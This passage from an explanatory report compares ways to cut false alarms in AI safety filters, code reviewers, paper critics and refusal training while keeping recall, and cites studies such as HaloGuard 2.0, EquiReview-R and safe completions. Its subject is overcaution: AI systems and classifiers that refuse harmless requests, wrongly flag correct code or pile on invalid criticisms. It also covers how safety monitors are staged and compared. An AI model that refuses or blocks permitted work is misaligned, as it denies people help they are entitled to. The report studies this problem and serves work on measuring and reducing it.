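Changing the threshold only moves the filter along this curve. A better filter has a higher curve, so it might catch the same 80% of harmful requests with a false-alarm rate of 5%. AUROC, the score that made the agents' critic look so accurate, is the area under the curve.

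Switching from the original threshold to the lenient one would cut false alarms by 87%, but it would also let through 18 harmful requests instead of 10. A drop in flags, such as the 85% drop in Fable 5's biology fallbacks, therefore isn't enough to show that a filter has improved.

The comparison is harder when a new filter has fewer false alarms but lower recall. Suppose it catches 70% of harmful requests with a false-alarm rate of 4%. The old filter could also reach 70% recall if the operator applied the lenient threshold to a random five-eighths of requests and the original threshold to the rest. Its false-alarm rate would then be about 4.6%, so nearly all of the new filter's apparent improvement comes from its lower recall.

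### Training on matched pairs

Training a filter on more harmless answers can reduce false alarms but also let more harm through. Lenin and colleagues tried this while developing HaloGuard 2.0, relabeling 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding unsafe answers to match. The false-alarm rate halved, but recall fell by 17 percentage points because the filter had started to classify whole topics as safe. Ignoring half of the filter's flags at random would have lowered recall even more, but raising the flagging threshold might have worked just as well as the relabeling.

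The team then tested whether the filter's decisions depended on the answers at all. They used 332 pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that stayed safe and one that turned harmful partway through. The filter flagged both answers in 45.8% of pairs, neither in 40.4%, and only the harmful one in 13.9%. It never flagged only the safe one. Its decisions depended mostly on the prompt, which the two answers share. Nearly 98% of the unsafe answers in its training data were harmful from the first word, so it had little training in detecting where an answer turns harmful.

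For the next round of training, Lenin and colleagues created about 106,000 new answers, pairing each safe answer with an unsafe one that responded to the same prompt in similar words and at similar length. The same model had to write both answers in a pair, because otherwise the filter could learn to recognize a writing style instead of harm. In an early attempt where different models wrote the safe and unsafe answers, the share of pairs judged correctly rose from 13.9% to 88%, but the average F1 on six public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points.

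They trained a copy of the filter on the new pairs and averaged its internal weights with those of the original. Across the six benchmarks, the false-alarm rate fell from 23.0% to 14.3% and recall rose from 69.8% to 80.5%. Both rates improved, so a change of threshold can't explain the result. On WildGuard, the benchmark closest to a comparison at equal recall, false alarms fell from 14.1% to 4.9% while misses rose from 28.7% to 30.1%. On Aegis 2.0, false alarms hardly changed (27.7% to 27.0%), and the gain was almost entirely in recall.

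The improvement may be smaller on other data, because many of the pairs targeted the filter's mistakes on these same benchmarks. In an earlier round, averaging the weights also lowered recall for harm that begins partway through an answer, from 72.6% for the copy trained only on the pairs to 47.6% for the averaged version. The averaged version did, however, have a higher F1 on the benchmarks.

Training data also affects how often chatbots themselves refuse. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that models trained on reasons for declining, but not on the usual refusal statements, answered more harmless requests that look dangerous. This gain is hard to judge without knowing what share of harmful requests the models still decline.

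### Testing the reviewer's own fix

When a code reviewer rejects a program and proposes a fix, a computer can check whether the fix was needed. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs the original program and the fixed one on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. There are four possible outcomes:

- Both programs pass and behave the same way, so the fix was unnecessary and the filter accepts the original.
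- The original passes and the fix fails, so the filter also accepts the original.
- The original fails and the fix passes, so the rejection stands.
- Both fail, so the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and lets the reviewer judge again, up to twice, with the failed tests in view. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

They applied this to the prompt that caused the most false alarms, which asks for a verdict, an explanation and a fix. The table shows averages across the five models. We calculated the average miss rates from each model's published results.

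| Benchmark | False alarms before | False alarms after | Misses before | Misses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

For GPT-4o on HumanEval, the filter removed 78 false alarms and let through three more buggy programs. Few operators would reject that trade, since recall barely fell.

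However, the result depends on having good tests. The filter used the benchmark's own tests, and a programmer with tests that thorough could run them and skip the reviewer. The method should be most useful where tests are incomplete, but it is also riskier there. Jin and Chen describe the tests in QuixBugs as often shallow, and on that benchmark misses rose by one program in 40 for four of the five models. They didn't report how the filter performs with only the tests that GPT-4o wrote, which would be closer to the situation of a programmer with no tests.

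Some false alarms have a single known cause, and adding a sentence to the reviewer's prompt may be enough to prevent them. For example, Apple told its reviewer that a tool call doesn't need results to be complete.

### Checking criticisms before adding more

Most written work has no tests to run, but a critic can still check its complaints against the text. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EquiReview-R, a system that reviews scientific papers. It starts with a long list of complaints from another AI reviewer, E3. For each one, it records where the alleged fault is, the strongest evidence for and against it, and what would settle the question. It then keeps the complaint, narrows it, merges it with another or removes it. A serious complaint that it can't settle stays visible.

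After this, the system looks for faults that the review missed. It searches once without the existing complaints, so that they don't influence the search, and once with them, to find neglected subjects. This order prevents new complaints from being added to unchecked ones. An earlier version changed none of the initial complaints in 320 reviews, because its revision step considered only complaints that already had a provisional verdict.

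The researchers fixed the method before testing it on 271 papers not used to develop it. "Overcritique" in the table is the share of papers whose review still contained a major complaint that should have been removed or narrowed. "Omission" is the share whose review lacked a major valid complaint or left a major question unresolved. "Coverage" is the share of reference-list issues that the reviews raised.

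| System | Overcritique | Omission | Coverage | Complaints per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | 15.5% | 14.4% | 95.4% | 17.6 |
| E3 with extra computation | 17.3% | 13.7% | 96.1% | 21.9 |
| EquiReview-R | 8.1% | 12.5% | 95.1% | 12.9 |

EquiReview-R reduced overcritique by 7.4 percentage points compared with E3 (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 11.6). Coverage fell by 0.3 points (interval from a loss of 1.1 to a gain of 0.5). EquiReview-R makes about three times as many model calls as E3, but the extra computation can't explain the result, since E3 with the same computation produced more complaints and slightly more overcritique. Switching off the step that checks complaints raised overcritique to 14.2%.

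A second test used pairs of nearly identical texts, one with a planted fault and one without. EquiReview-R found 95.8% of the planted faults and falsely flagged 3.3% of the clean versions. E3 with extra computation found 96.7% of the faults but falsely flagged 10.8% of the clean versions. EquiReview-R therefore did not avoid false alarms simply by flagging less in every text.

The weakest part of the study is the judging. Three versions of GPT-5.6 decided which complaints were valid and which were major, and models from one family may make the same mistakes. The two main judges often disagreed about whether a complaint was major, although three-quarters of the reduction in overcritique came from cases where they agreed. All the papers were about AI, so a medical journal, for example, would need its own test.

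### Revising only some answers

When a model revises its own answers, a revision that spoils a right answer is the equivalent of a false alarm. Zhang tested "gates", small classifiers that decide whether a model should revise an answer. A gate uses signals from the first answer, such as the model's confidence and whether the answer's format is correct. It learns from labeled examples in which revision helped or did harm.

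A useful gate has to beat two simpler policies, never revising and always revising. The table shows accuracy under all three policies for some of the models.

| Model and task | Never revise | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions about a passage | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school math | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, causal claims | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
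| Qwen3-Coder-30B, causal claims | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, causal claims | 81.7% | 40.4% | 80.5% |

The first gate did very well. If all three figures cover the same questions, it must have allowed fixes worth at least 5.2 points and blocked damage worth at least 13.7. For Llama, revising produced almost all of the improvement, and the gate added only 0.6 points. The gate for Qwen3-Coder blocked a gain of nearly 28 points. A developer who compared the gated results only with the unrevised answers would have seen no harm and missed that loss.

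Zhang also tested a selector that chose one of the three policies for each model and task. In 10 of 82 cases, the selected policy was still less accurate than never revising.

These results are exploratory. Zhang could not confirm for every gate that the test questions were separate from those used to tune it, so some of the reported gains may be too high. Each gate also needs labeled examples, and nobody has tested whether a gate trained for one model or task works for another. An operator with few labeled examples would probably do better to use a small pilot to choose between always revising and never revising.

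### Staged filters

In the simplest staged filter, a stronger check reads only what a cheap one flags, and the filter blocks an item only if both flag it. *Agentic Security* (2026) shows that if the two checks make their errors independently, their rates multiply:

combined recall = first recall × second recall

combined false-alarm rate = first false-alarm rate × second false-alarm rate

Two checks that each have 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would together have about 90% recall and a 0.25% false-alarm rate. To compare them fairly with a single check, a developer has to loosen both until their combined recall is back at 95%, which requires about 97.5% from each. Even if loosening them doubled each check's false-alarm rate to 10%, the combined rate would be 1%, a fifth of the single check's 5%.

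Claude Code's reviewer uses a second check to review the first check's flags. Based on its published rates, the second check upheld about 89% of the correct flags but only about 5% of the false alarms. That is a good tradeoff, but the second check still let more harm through, so the reviewer doesn't meet the equal-recall test unless the first check becomes stricter.

A second check adds no benefit if it repeats the first one's mistakes. *Agentic Security* warns that this tends to happen when both checks use the same family of models with different prompts. It recommends that the second check use another provider, look at different evidence, or apply a fixed rule.

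#### Anthropic's classifiers

The two intermediate designs of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers differed mainly in staging: one used a single classifier and the other used two stages. They flagged almost the same share of live traffic, and attackers found 8.9 serious weaknesses per million attempts in the single classifier and 8.8 in the two-stage version. Staging therefore made little difference to either measure, though the weakness rates are based on only two weaknesses in one system and five in the other.

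The cost fell by a factor of 5.4. A newer second-stage model alone accounts for a factor of about three, so staging and the other changes together contributed a factor of slightly less than two.

For the final system, Anthropic replaced the first check with a "probe", a very small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal signals as it writes. When the probe detects possible harm, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines their scores. To test this combination, Anthropic set each candidate system to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, then measured how many recorded attacks got through. This test holds false alarms fixed and compares misses, the reverse of the equal-recall test.

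The probe and classifier together stopped more attacks than two classifiers did, apparently because a probe and a classifier make fewer of the same mistakes. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, even though all of them flagged the same share of WildChat conversations. Scientists can therefore be blocked more often even when the average false-alarm rate stays the same.

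#### Sending only doubtful cases

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) describe a different design in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A probe lets a request through if its score is low and flags it if the score is high. A language model decides only the cases in between. This design can reduce misses as well as false alarms, because the language model also checks some requests that the probe alone would have let through.

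The probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash both missed 8.58% of short requests for help with cyberattacks, so their false alarm rates on short requests can be compared directly. The probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, while Gemini flagged 14.1%. On ordinary requests, Gemini had fewer false alarms, flagging 0.3% compared with the probe's 0.7%. At this miss rate, the probe would suit a security company better, and Gemini would suit a general chatbot better.

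Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini gave a lower overall error than either check alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using Gemini for everything. The test data deliberately differed from the training data, which makes the result more convincing. However, the error bars are wide, and the researchers used the test results to pick the best range of scores to send to Gemini. Their overall error also weights false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as misses, so a lower error doesn't prove that recall held steady.

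Operators can adjust the middle range. Widening it lowers the miss rate but sends more cases to the expensive check (*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, 2025).

### Responses softer than a refusal

Some false alarms will remain with any of these methods, so developers also try to make each one less disruptive. Fable 5's fallback to a weaker model does this, and so do the "safe completions" that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The person may be planning a celebration or building a bomb. A model trained to judge the person's intent has to either answer in full or refuse.

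Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe training that judges the answer instead. Their reward for each answer is:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A clearly dangerous answer gets no credit however helpful it is, and a bare refusal is safe but gets little. The model can score well by answering in full, by giving only general information, or by declining with an explanation and a useful alternative. For example, it might tell the school caretaker never to combine bleach with ammonia, without explaining how to produce the gas.

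Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in whether their safety training taught safe completion or refusal. People compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The safe-completion model gave a third fewer answers that were rated clearly unsafe. In a separate automated evaluation, it did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for illicit help, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably mild.

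Safety held up overall, but the helpfulness gain doesn't directly measure whether honest users were wrongly refused less often. In the automated evaluation, helpfulness rose by far the most on malicious requests, where a plain refusal scored 1 out of 4 and a refusal with safety information could score 2. It rose only slightly on harmless and ambiguous requests. A better measure of over-refusal comes from 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of which were harmless but looked dangerous. Across that set, helpfulness rose by about half a point on the four-point scale and safety stayed the same.

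Later research casts doubt on one part of the approach. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of requests, each with harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same task. They tested 20 models and scored each answer for helpfulness, counting unsafe answers as zero. The best model averaged 0.56 out of 1, and the average across all models was 0.42.

General answers to ambiguous requests were still often unsafe, because even an overview can reveal a weak point or explain how something works. Answers that first turned the request into a safer task, and then helped with it in detail, were unsafe much less often. When a model answered both the harmless and the ambiguous version safely, its helpfulness hardly differed between them (a drop of 0.04). Most of the usefulness lost on ambiguous requests therefore came from saying too much rather than from holding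 back. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all the scoring and was also one of the models tested.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, keeping the refusal but adding an explanation and constructive alternatives. This would help the caretaker less than an answer would, but the model wouldn't have to decide how much detail is safe.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it needs | Did recall hold? | Shown outside its own test set? |
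|---|---|---|---|
| Matched training pairs (HaloGuard 2.0) | Many paired answers and retraining | Yes, it rose by 10.7 points | No, the benchmarks' errors guided the training |
| Testing the proposed fix (Jin and Chen) | Good tests and code that can run | Nearly, misses rose by 0.1 to 2 points on average | On three benchmarks, but with their own tests |
| Checking each criticism (EquiReview-R) | About three times the model calls | Nearly, coverage fell by 0.3 points | Yes, on unseen papers about AI |
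| Gates for revision (Zhang) | Labeled examples for each model and task | Varied, and some gates blocked most useful revisions | Not established |
| Two-stage classifier (Anthropic) | A cheap first check | About the same rate of weaknesses found | Yes, on live traffic and new attacks |
| Probe and language model (Kramár and colleagues) | Access to the model's internal signals | Not held fixed | Partly, on new kinds of data but with settings chosen from the results |
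| Safe completions (Yuan and colleagues) | Retraining the chatbot | Yes overall, with a small loss on some malicious requests | On real prompts, in the developer's own evaluation |

EquiReview-R comes closest to passing the full test, because the researchers fixed the method in advance, measured both kinds of error on new papers and controlled for extra computation. Jin and Chen's filter removes far more false alarms, but only for work that a computer can test. The evidence for Anthropic's two-stage classifier is the most realistic, but the classifier's main benefit was lower cost.

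The remedies act at different points, so an operator could combine several of them, for example by training a filter on matched pairs, sending doubtful cases to a stronger check and giving a partial answer when doubt remains. None of these studies tested such a combination, and the combined gain may be smaller than the sum of the separate gains, since two remedies may remove the same false alarms.

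An operator can run the equal-recall test on any of them by setting the old and new versions to the same recall on labeled harmful examples, then counting each version's false alarms on a sample of real requests. Finding enough harmful examples is the hard part. If a filter catches 90 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 83% to 94%, so a loss of several points could easily go unnoticed.
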